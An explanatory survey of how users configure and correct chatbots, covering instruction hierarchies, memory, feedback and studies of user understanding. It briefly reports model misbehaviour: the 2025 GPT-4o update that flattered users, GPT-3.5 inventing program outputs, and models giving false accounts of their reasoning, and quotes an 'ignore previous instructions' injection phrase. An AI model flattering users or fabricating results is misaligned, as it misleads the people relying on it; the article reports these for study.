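# Configuring and correcting language models, and what users understand of how they behave

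## What users can change in a language model, and what it means to understand one

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, let people converse with such a model. Early users could do little more than type a question and read the answer. Users can now also write standing instructions, pick a tone, build an assistant for a particular job, delete things the product remembers about them, rate answers, and tell the model that it got something wrong. *Participation* here means configuring, judging or correcting a model as its user rather than its developer.

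People disagree about what users gain from configuring and correcting a language model. Some think users learn how a model tends to behave by setting it up, correcting it and watching how it responds. Others think users need some idea of how a model works before they can steer it well. Sceptics think the controls mainly give people a feeling of being in charge. All of these views depend on what the controls can change and on what counts as understanding a model.

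### The layers behind an answer

A company first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that turn incoming text into outgoing text, until the model tends to give the sort of answers the company wants. The weights normally stay fixed once people are using the model. Each time someone sends a message, the product combines everything else that shapes the answer into one long document: the company's instructions, the user's standing instructions, perhaps some stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and the new message. The model replies to the whole document. It carries nothing over to the next conversation unless the product saves something and includes it in the new document.

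The provider, the company that makes the model, may also write down how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec and trains its models towards it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present. The article also distinguishes the model, which the Spec describes, from the product around it, which includes custom instructions and memory.

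The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the model or the product places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In *Who Controls the Conversation*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) give the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content. A user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the model refuses. A user who has never heard of system prompts could easily conclude that the model cannot draw cartoon characters. Neumann, Pi and Singh warn about this kind of mistake, in which people attribute to the model itself a behavior that comes from instructions the company wrote and could delete at any time.

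Custom instructions are instructions that the user writes once and the product adds to later conversations. Memory is a store of notes about the user, which the product may write itself. The current conversation includes the model's earlier replies and any files or web pages added to it.

### Which instruction takes precedence

These layers can contradict one another, so a provider needs a rule for conflicts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A developer here is anyone who builds a product on the model, such as a shop with a customer-service bot.

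The October 2025 edition of the Spec sets out the full ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command (OpenAI, 2025). *Root* rules are at the top, and no message can switch them off. The standard example is the refusal to help build a bomb. *System* instructions come next. Only OpenAI can issue them, and they let the company vary its rules by product or by the user's age. Below them are *developer* instructions, then *user* instructions, and then *guidelines*, which are defaults of tone and style. Web pages, quoted text and the output of tools have no authority of their own, so a page containing the words "ignore previous instructions" should have no effect. What people usually call the system prompt can therefore contain both OpenAI's system instructions and the product builder's developer instructions.

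To apply the ranking, the model should collect every instruction that might be relevant to the request, then discard any that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-ranked one. It should also discard any instruction that a later message at the same level contradicts, and any that looks like a mistake. If a user asks for French and, three messages later, for German, the model should use German. If a shop has restricted its bot to questions about orders, the bot should not write a poem for a user who asks for one.

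Much of the Spec consists of defaults, some of which are easier to override than others. Users can override guidelines implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but users have to override them explicitly, because OpenAI does not want a model's stance on facts to change based on its impression of the user.

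OpenAI issued a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with a section on past conversations, memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, preferences that the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. A user's history can override guidelines, however. So a remembered preference for blunt language can change the tone of an answer, but it should not change the facts, and an explicit request for tact should override it.

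The rest of the ranking did not change in the revision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", although individual rules moved within it. For example, OpenAI demoted the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level, which on paper lets a user waive it. Other providers use a broadly similar ranking. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic set baseline rules, application builders add theirs, and the user's persistent preferences have the lowest priority.

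All of this describes how a model should treat instructions. Training makes a model tend to follow the order of precedence, but does not enforce it as ordinary software enforces access permissions, and models depart from it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found that the models did not follow them consistently. OpenAI gives several reasons why its own models fall short. Training can lag behind a new edition of the Spec or teach unwanted behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also have learned to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

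Research on written instructions is just as mixed. In a review of 287 papers, Neumann and colleagues found studies in which such instructions reduced unsafe output or helped a model resolve conflicts between values. In others, models followed built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that users had defined. A custom instruction can therefore fail even when it is permitted, clear and in force.

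### What a user can see

Users see their own messages, the model's replies and sometimes what the model exchanges with tools such as a search engine. They generally do not see the system prompt. Most providers keep theirs confidential and tell the model not to reveal it, although some now publish part or all of the text. Their reasons for secrecy include protecting their methods and making safeguards harder to bypass. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users and found that they wanted to see more.

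OpenAI describes two other things that users can't fully see. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user gets at most a summary of it. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, ChatGPT shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened or which parts remain. An instruction can still be visible in the conversation when the model no longer has it, and the user has no way of telling.

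The hidden layers also change. During one week in July 2025, xAI repeatedly rewrote the prompt of its chatbot Grok, removing and adding lines about political incorrectness, after the bot had produced hate speech. Within months, Anthropic's published prompts for its model Claude went from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic examples. Providers' rulebooks also change, though more slowly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the October edition. Someone who learned by experience how a chatbot behaved in July may have an outdated picture of it by November.

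### What each control changes

Most of the controls add or remove text, and a few send the company data that it may use to train a later model. Whether a company trains on a person's chats depends on its policy, the type of account and often a setting. None of the controls changes the weights of the model the person is talking to.

| Control | Present conversation | Later conversations | Training of future models |
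|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Depends on the product | Yes, until the user removes them | Not directly |
| Personality setting | Depends on the product | Yes, until the user changes it | Not directly |
| Custom assistant | Yes, inside that assistant | Yes, for everyone who uses it | Not directly |
| Editing memory | Does not undo what the chat already contains | Yes | Not directly |
| Correction in the chat | Yes | Only if the product saves it | Possibly, if the company trains on chats |
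| Thumbs up or down | No | No | Possibly |

Custom instructions and personality settings work alike, except that the company writes the text behind a personality setting in advance. Both persist, which makes them useful but also causes problems. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research-gathering tool to return only peer-reviewed work. The field then shifted towards preprints and papers from AI companies, and for months that one line in a memory file kept Illingworth from seeing much of the best new work. No error message appeared, because the tool was following its instructions. The only symptom was that colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found.

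A custom assistant is a version of the chatbot that a user sets up with its own instructions and can often share. OpenAI says that people who make custom assistants for ChatGPT can act as developers, whose instructions outrank those of whoever is chatting. Neumann and colleagues put the same makers at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy, beneath platform and developer rules that they can neither read nor change. The two accounts partly describe different relationships, since the maker of an assistant has authority over its users but not over OpenAI. People who use someone else's assistant are also subject to its maker's instructions, which add another layer of text they can't see.

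Editing memory means changing or deleting the stored notes. KIberblick reports that the October 2026 Spec contains several rules about memory. The model should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and it must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something when it does not know whether it has. It should also answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context, so KIberblick suggests that users test the system by asking why an answer was personalised. Illingworth's experience is a reason for caution about that test. Illingworth found the forgotten line by reading the file, and writes that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed it.

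Telling a model in the chat that its answer was wrong is the most natural way for users to correct it, but the effect is easy to overestimate. The correction becomes part of the conversation. Because later user instructions supersede earlier ones, the model should follow it in later replies for as long as it stays within the text the model can process. The model does not learn from the correction as a colleague would. The next conversation starts without it unless the product has saved it to memory, and other users' conversations are unaffected.

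A single thumbs-down has no noticeable effect for the person who clicks it, but enough clicks can change a model for everybody. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users excessively, which the Model Spec discouraged. *SpecEval* quotes OpenAI's explanation, which pointed to training changes meant to take better account of user feedback. These included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The raters therefore influenced the model in a way that no individual rater could have noticed or intended. OpenAI first responded by editing the system prompt, because that is much quicker than retraining.

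### Functional and structural mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of a system, which they use to guess what it will do next. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *From Use to Oversight*, borrowing from earlier research on music recommendation. A *functional* mental model is knowing how to use a system. A *structural* mental model is knowing both how to use it and how it works.

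Suppose a user tells a chatbot to stop using bullet points, and it does, but they return the following week in a new conversation. A user with only a functional model knows that asking works, and may conclude that the chatbot is unreliable or has got worse. A user with a structural model knows that the request was text in the earlier conversation, which the product did not carry over to the new one, and so moves the request to the custom instructions. If the bullet points still appear, but only in the chatbot on an employer's website, this user can reasonably suspect the employer's system prompt.

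A structural model in this sense requires no mathematics and leaves a great deal unexplained, such as why a language model gets one sum right and a similar one wrong. Nobody has a complete structural model. OpenAI says of its own models that no single person can hold all their behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. A user needs a structural model only good enough to predict the behaviour that affects the task.

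### How researchers measure understanding

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is to show them a question, ask whether the model will answer it correctly (or what it will say), and compare their prediction with what happens. If a model is right four times in five, someone who always predicts success will also be right four times in five, while knowing nothing about where it fails. A useful test therefore checks whether people expect the model to fail on the questions it actually gets wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people find this hard, and struggle to apply what they have seen of a model's successes and failures in one subject to another.

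A related method compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's accuracy. People rate how likely each answer is to be correct, and the researcher checks. If they are well calibrated, about 90% of the answers they rate at 90% are correct. If their confidence is too high, they over-trust the model, meaning they believe it is more reliable than it is. Some experiments compare people's confidence with the model's own internal confidence instead, and the difference is the calibration gap. Calibration has a weakness similar to prediction's. Someone who rates every answer from an 80%-accurate model at 80% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

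Other measures concern what people do. *Over-reliance* is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person in a hurry may accept an answer they do not much believe.

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. It does not distinguish people who followed the model from people who would have given the same answer anyway. To separate these cases, researchers ask for an answer before they show the advice. They can then count how often people switch to the model's answer or, when the answer is a number, calculate the *weight of advice*. This is the distance a person moved towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If someone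 first guesses 40, hears 60 from the model and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight measures how much the model influenced the person, but not whether they were wise to move, which depends on whether 60 was a good answer.

Researchers can deal with that last problem by planting errors, because they then know which outputs are wrong. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools write a cover letter under time pressure, using an assistant that suggested sentences. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of two videos. One video explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it worked. Some suggestions contained deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes, which almost anyone can recognise and fix.

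The researchers expected the people with the structural explanation to catch more of the mistakes, and a pilot with eight participants had suggested they would: 11% of the suggestions that the structural group accepted were ungrammatical, compared with 22% in the functional group. In the full experiment, people who had seen the structural video understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept flawed suggestions at a higher rate and handed in letters with more grammatical errors. Rismani and her colleagues suggest that knowing how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much. The experiment shows that people can understand a system better and still oversee it worse, but one experiment of this size, with grammar mistakes and novices, cannot establish a general rule. The reversal from the pilot also shows how unstable results from small samples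 are.

It also illustrates why self-report, a very common measure and the easiest to collect, is the weakest evidence of understanding. A researcher who had only asked these participants how usable the assistant was would have picked the wrong group as the better overseers. People judge how well they understand a system by consulting the same mental model that is being tested, and a mistaken mental model can feel as complete as a correct one. A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot adjusts to them personally after each thumbs-down will sincerely report understanding the button. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly note that people who rely more on a language model may feel surer of their final answers without being right more often. Self-report is still the only way to find out whether people *feel* in control, which is worth knowing but is different from whether they understand the system.

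Behavioural measures are also harder to apply to language models. Counting acceptances and rejections works for a system that recommends A or B. But a chatbot's answer may have correct facts and weak logic, and the user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and adopt the framing without noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's wording remains in the final text, tracking influence turn by turn, recording whether people click through to sources, and following up days or weeks later to see whether the advice worked out. Most existing experiments are simpler, so their results come mainly from tasks with clear right answers.

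### Why rejecting more answers is not the same as judging better

An example shows what readers can miss by looking only at those numbers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user can accept each answer, or reject it and work the question out alone. Working alone, the user would get half of any set of questions right.

| What the user does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final score |
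|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Rejects a random quarter | 15 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 72.5 |
| Rejects 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 5 of 20 | 5 of 80 | 85 |

A user who accepts every answer scores 80 and has 100% over-reliance, because they accept all the wrong answers too. If the user instead becomes suspicious in general and rejects 25 answers at random, on average 5 of those are wrong and 20 are right. This lowers over-reliance to 75%, but it also lowers the score to 72.5, because the 75 accepted answers include 60 correct ones and the user gets only 12.5 of the other 25 right.

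The user in the last row rejects fewer answers, 20 in all, but picks them well. The accepted answers include 75 correct ones, and the user solves 10 of the 20 rejected questions, which makes 85. In this set-up every wrong answer rejected adds half a point on average and every right answer rejected costs half a point:

score = 80 + (wrong answers rejected − right answers rejected) / 2

Doubting a model's answers helps only if more of the doubted answers are wrong than right. If the model gives four right answers for every wrong one, doubting answers at random doesn't help, because on average four in five of the doubted answers will be right. The more accurate the model is, the more selective a user has to be.

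The effect on the score also depends on how accurate the user is. Someone who could answer 90% of the questions correctly alone would gain from rejecting a random quarter of the model's answers, scoring 82.5. That person is better than the model and would do best to ignore it. So when an experiment reports that a warning or a training course reduced over-reliance, the figure could describe either the user who scored 72.5 or the one who scored 85. Distinguishing between them also requires the rate at which people rejected correct answers, or their final accuracy.

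## The view that configuring and correcting a model teaches people how it behaves

People usually learn how a device behaves by using it, and supporters of user participation think the same is true of language models. Users cannot tell from a chatbot's answers alone how far those answers depend on the instructions behind them, but they can get some evidence by changing one line of the instructions and asking the same question again. Supporters think users can learn from every setting in this way. They think users can also learn from corrections, because the next answer gives a clue to whether the model misunderstood the request or cannot do the task.

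Users also run into problems that the company did not think to test for. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which ordinary users quickly detected harmful behaviour that expert audits had missed, because the behaviour appeared only in particular settings or looked harmful only to particular people.

Practice may improve people's judgement of a system as well. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, people played a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and those who won more often estimated the partner's abilities more accurately. They may have learned what it could do by winning, but people who judged its abilities well from the start would also have won more.

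Configuring and correcting a model could help people notice errors, make them feel more in control, or make them better at predicting what the model will do in a case they haven't tried. Only the ability to predict is an understanding of how the model behaves, and people can gain the other benefits without it. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a source knows that it sometimes does this, but may have no idea when it will happen again.

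### Learning by correcting, before language models

Researchers studied this kind of learning long before chatbots became popular. In 2003, Fails and Olsen popularised the phrase *interactive machine learning* in a paper about a program that learned to separate the parts of an image. A person corrected its mistakes, the program learned from the corrections, and the person checked the new result and corrected it again. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues compared what such systems learn to a computer program. A system that learns from one person's habits follows rules that no programmer wrote, and that person has to debug the rules when they are wrong.

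Two years later the group tested how much people learn about a system by adjusting it. For *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) built an internet radio service called AuPair and asked 62 people to use it for at least two hours over five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or adding rules, such as never playing songs from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in using AuPair. A randomly chosen half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including where it got its descriptions of artists and how it used them to identify similar artists.

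On the first and last days, participants answered six questions. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and participants chose which of four actions would best achieve it. This comes close to measuring how well people can predict the system, because the right choice depends on how it would respond. Scores ran from −24 to +24, and more confident answers gained or lost more points.

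People who had received a 15-minute explanation of how AuPair worked scored higher on both days than those who had not, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The group without the explanation did not catch up after five days of rating songs and adding rules, but its members' average confidence that they understood the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the other group's 5.3.

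This counts against the idea that people learn by doing, but does not refute it. Among people who had received the explanation, those who made more adjustments also improved their scores more (a correlation of 0.39). Among the others, the correlation was 0.01. Practice may help people refine an understanding that is already roughly right. Alternatively, people whose understanding was improving may have found more adjustments worth making, which is closer to Kulesza and colleagues' interpretation. With only about 30 people in each group, the study was too small to show which explanation is right. AuPair also gave its users little to learn from, since it never showed why it had chosen a song.

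The group proposed *explanatory debugging* to address that problem. The system shows the reasons for each decision, and the user corrects the reasons as well as the decision. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) argue in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that an explanation should be true to how the system works and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming the reader. Users should be able to edit the explanation itself, undo their edits, and see even the small changes each edit makes.

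Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program with one folder for hockey and one for baseball. To sort a new message, it combined the number of messages already in each folder with the words in the new one. It estimated how typical a word was of a folder like this:

probability of a word in a folder = (times seen + extra count) / (total times seen + total extra counts)

The extra count is normally 1 for each word, which stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug let users change it. Suppose the program tracks ten words, which have appeared 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and "goalie" accounts for one of those appearances. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (40 + 10), or 4%. If the user drags the bar for "goalie" up to raise its extra count to 11, the probability becomes (1 + 11) / (40 + 20), or 20%. Messages that mention goalies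 are now more likely to go to the hockey folder. The user has given the program a reason for filing those messages there, instead of relying on it to learn the reason from a few refiled messages.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty of them used the full version. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only put messages in the right folder, which is closer to what a thumbs-down button offers. People with the full version labelled 47 messages on average, against 182 for the others, but their sorters were more accurate, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. That advantage depended on the program's short list of words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the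 sorters of people who had only labelled messages scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87, because those people had supplied many more examples.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants 12 short messages on new topics and asked which folder the program would choose, and why. They graded only the reasons, because people could get the folder right by guessing. Users of the full version averaged 15.8 out of 24, and the others averaged 10.4. Most of the gap came from words that the program used even though they had no obvious connection with the topic. Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although the full version explained on screen what effect folder size had.

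The experiment tested explanations and richer controls together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. (Honeycutt and colleagues have since studied the effect of feedback alone.) Users of the full version could also see a list of the program's important words during the test. Even so, labelling 182 messages taught people little about the program beyond the obvious words. Correcting a system seems to teach people much more when they can see why it went wrong.

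### Showing and changing a chatbot's picture of its user

EluciDebug could show its reasons because they consisted of a list of words and the sizes of two folders. Nothing inside a language model is that easy to read, and asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, note that models often produce convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, instead used the model's internals to show what the chatbot had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change those inferences. The model was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old.

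A model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it recalculates at each layer. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every conversation. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the activations contained information about the user. They first needed conversations in which they knew the user's traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write about 13,900, each with an imaginary user of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

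They then added the beginning of a sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last word in each layer. From these they trained *probes*. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

probability that the user is female = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

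Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on made-up conversations that the researchers had not used in training. TalkTuner ran the probes during a conversation and showed the results as percentages beside the chat. All four attributes began as "unknown".

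Being able to read something from the activations doesn't prove that it affects the answers. To test that, and to make the dashboard editable, the researchers trained a second set of probes, whose weights give a direction in which to push the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

When a user set the gender to male, for example, TalkTuner pushed the activations in the "male" direction while the model wrote a new answer. To check the method, the researchers generated answers to 30 questions for each attribute under opposite settings. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. Some effects were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

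Chen and colleagues then had 19 people, mostly students and researchers, ask for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person tried an ordinary chat window, a version that displayed the dashboard, and one that also let them change it. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

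Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. Three got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic setting. He also kept getting suggestions for dresses, and saw on the dashboard that the chatbot had wrongly classed him as a woman, which explained the suggestions.

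These are good examples of what the learning-by-doing view predicts, since even the researchers had not anticipated the shortened holiday. Participants also reported feeling more in control and finding the chatbot more transparent. But the researchers did not ask them to predict how it would respond to a new question or setting, so although they found biases and felt in control, they may not have understood the chatbot any better. One changed answer is also weak evidence for a general rule. Setting an attribute to 100% may push the model further than an ordinary conversation would, and a regenerated answer can differ for reasons unrelated to the setting.

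### What users work out by correcting chatbots

Most people have no such dashboard and have to work out how a model behaves from its replies. Fan and colleagues studied users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a fictional character, on apps such as Character.AI and Replika. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms about companions that had made discriminatory remarks. They also interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such companions, and watched them try again.

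All 20 participants thought of the companion, at least sometimes, as a baby that needed patient teaching and that bad users could corrupt. Seventeen also described it as a machine whose prejudices came from its training data, its design or its developers. Eleven saw it as a cosplayer, or costumed performer, and blamed the role it was playing, such as a playboy or a domineering chief executive. Most participants held more than one of these theories.

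The theories only loosely influenced what people did. People who saw the AI as a machine tended to use the controls, by rewinding the conversation, regenerating or rewriting a reply, or giving it a low rating. Those who saw it as a baby reasoned with it, coaxed it or got angry. Those who saw it as a cosplayer corrected it by rewriting the character's description or stepping outside the story with a note marked "out of character", a convention from role-playing communities.

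Some participants reached conclusions through trial and error that fit how chatbots work. One noticed that the companion's opening lines and introduction shaped its personality at first, but that a long, gentle conversation gradually outweighed them. When the same person talked to the companion from a new account, the discriminatory remarks came back, as one would expect if the model works from the text of each conversation separately. Another participant found that earlier prejudiced remarks could still affect the replies after a change to the character's settings, which makes sense for the same reason.

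Other conclusions were less well supported. One user feared that if someone taught a companion to make harassing remarks, it might suddenly make them to the next person. This could happen if the company trained the model on its users' chats, but normally not otherwise. Users would not be able to tell from the replies alone whether a companion had learned from other people's chats.

Fan and colleagues did not test these theories against how the apps worked, or ask users to predict what a companion would say. They measured success by users' impressions over a short period, and all of those users had posted publicly about the problem. Participants thought the effects of patient teaching lasted longer than those of rewinding, after which the remarks often returned. They also thought that stepping out of character produced quick apologies but did not remove the prejudice. Two people argued with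 their companions for hours without changing the companions' behavior, and came away distressed.

People using chatbots for work run into less personal problems. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from different disciplines to keep a diary of moments when a language model's response did not fit the situation, then discuss their entries in four three-hour workshops. They presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In their approach, which they call *co-construction*, users help decide what counts as good behaviour while they are using a model, because some conflicts of values only become visible during use.

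Several diary entries support that argument. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, planning mental health research, had deliberately avoided involving people in crisis, and the chatbot suggested that this choice did not fit the research approach. Someone without their expertise might have accepted either answer. Not everyone tried to fix such problems. Those who did mostly made their instructions more specific, but one participant started a new session to keep earlier prompts from affecting the next result. That person had apparently learned through use that the model's responses depend on the earlier conversation.

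In the workshops, participants designed controls that included a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, sliders for trading one value against another, and buttons for telling the model whether it had misunderstood the question or given an invalid answer. Some wanted help using the model less. One proposed a daily limit, and another said they had no interest in learning prompting tricks. Arzberger and colleagues accept that taking part should be optional and warn that it could become "performative" if a product acknowledges what users say without acting on it.

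Participants kept diaries of the errors they noticed, and in workshops they said what control they wanted. Nobody used the proposed controls, so the study cannot show whether they would help people predict how a model behaves or even correct it. The researchers also recruited only a small group, through their own academic contacts.

### Whether people can predict the chatbots they configure

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested prediction more directly. They asked people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, then compared the personality people expected with the one measured from the model's activations. The traits included empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

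Some participants could also see the reading as a circular chart. Compared with an ordinary interface, the chart increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how they revised their prompts. If supporters of learning by doing are right, people should use such a display to experiment, and there was little sign that they did. However, the researchers judged people's expectations against the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, rather than against what each chatbot wrote, so someone whose estimate disagreed with the reading might still have predicted the conversation well.

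*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 246 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt, talked to it, and then judged how it had behaved. Some saw no chart, some saw a fixed one, and others saw one that changed with each turn. The charts modestly improved people's predictions and judgements, by about a third of a standard deviation, and reduced their overconfidence in their ability to predict. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one.

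This is the best evidence here that people can learn to anticipate a language model by watching how it responds, although the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was again small. It is weaker evidence that they learn this by configuring and correcting a model, because the researchers were testing the charts. All the groups read a system prompt and had a conversation, and people who saw only the text, as most chatbot users do, did worse than those who also saw the charts.

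## The view that people must understand a model before they can steer it

Some people argue that users must understand a model before they can steer it, because an instruction or a correction is only as good as the user's idea of what went wrong. They think the controls are of limited use to someone with the wrong idea. Supporters of learning by doing instead expect people to understand a model better by using its controls.

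Suppose a chatbot's summary of a long report leaves out the last chapter. If the report was too long for the model to process in full, pasting in the chapter separately would solve the problem. If the user's custom instructions ask for short answers, editing them would solve it. If the model treated the chapter as unimportant, asking for the chapter by name would solve it. Writing "try again, and be more careful" addresses none of these causes, although the next summary may be better by luck.

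Finding the right correction can take knowledge of the model, the subject, or both. A historian may spot an invented source without knowing why chatbots invent them, while a software engineer who knows why may miss it. Studies often test both kinds of knowledge together, so it can be hard to tell which one people lack.

### Writing instructions and diagnosing errors

The best-known early evidence is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), in which Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues studied people without AI expertise trying to design prompts. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that even technically able people struggled to turn their goals into a good first prompt. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that everyday language makes these models look easier to use than they are.

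Newer models have replaced the ones in that study and in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), in which 16 people asked an AI assistant for help with software. One participant thought it worked like a search engine. Another typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification to make progress. Only two of the 16 broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants saw little use in written guidelines on prompting because they found it quicker to keep rewording their own prompts.

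Rewording a prompt is not a reliable way to learn, however. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, notes that the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts, so a better answer may have nothing to do with the new wording. The survey still describes prompting as a skill that even experienced users can find difficult.

In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) gave ten students with little or no programming experience 20 tasks on which GPT-3.5 had written a faulty program, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases. The students tried to get the programs fixed by talking to the model, and succeeded on 26% of the Python tasks and 10% of the SQL tasks.

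The students suggested corrections in more than half of the conversations, but only about 40% of those corrections were accurate. When a student accurately told the model what to change, it fixed the program 94% of the time in Python and 60% in SQL. Pasting the faulty program back in and leaving the model to find the error worked 30% of the time in Python and 11% in SQL. At least in Python, the main obstacle seems to have been the students' diagnosis of the errors. But the 94% probably overstates what a good diagnosis can achieve, because students may have diagnosed mainly the easier errors, which the model was also more likely to fix.

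Some students asked the model to show what the program would do when it ran. GPT-3.5 sometimes made up a result that matched the expected one, and students who believed it usually failed the task. Someone who knew that the model was writing a plausible result without running the program would have had reason to doubt it. Most of the students' other difficulties came from not knowing how to program. A professional programmer with no idea how GPT-3.5 worked could probably have corrected many of the errors. Ten other students used a version that explained its code in plain language and asked them to correct the explanation. They completed more tasks in less time without learning anything about language models.

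### Four barriers to useful feedback

Even frequent users of chatbots often give them poor feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about conversations that had gone wrong. Eleven worked at technology companies or universities and used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience of such tasks. The researchers compared the interviews with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which hold that people cooperate by being relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They identified four barriers to good feedback, each involving both the model and the user.

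The barrier of *common ground* arises when the model loses track of the goal and the user gives up trying to restore it. Ten of the 16 participants mentioned conversations that had drifted like this. One said it could take hours to give the chatbot the right context again, and that the alternative was to start a new chat.

*Verifiability* is the difficulty of checking whether an answer is right or whether the model has acted on a correction. One participant said that when a chatbot cites five papers, it makes up one or two. Checking takes time, and another participant admitted that when in a hurry, they copy and paste answers without thinking about giving feedback.

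*Communication* fails when users can't put the problem into words and the model doesn't ask what they mean. One participant said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." Others complained that the chatbot apologised and then gave the same answer.

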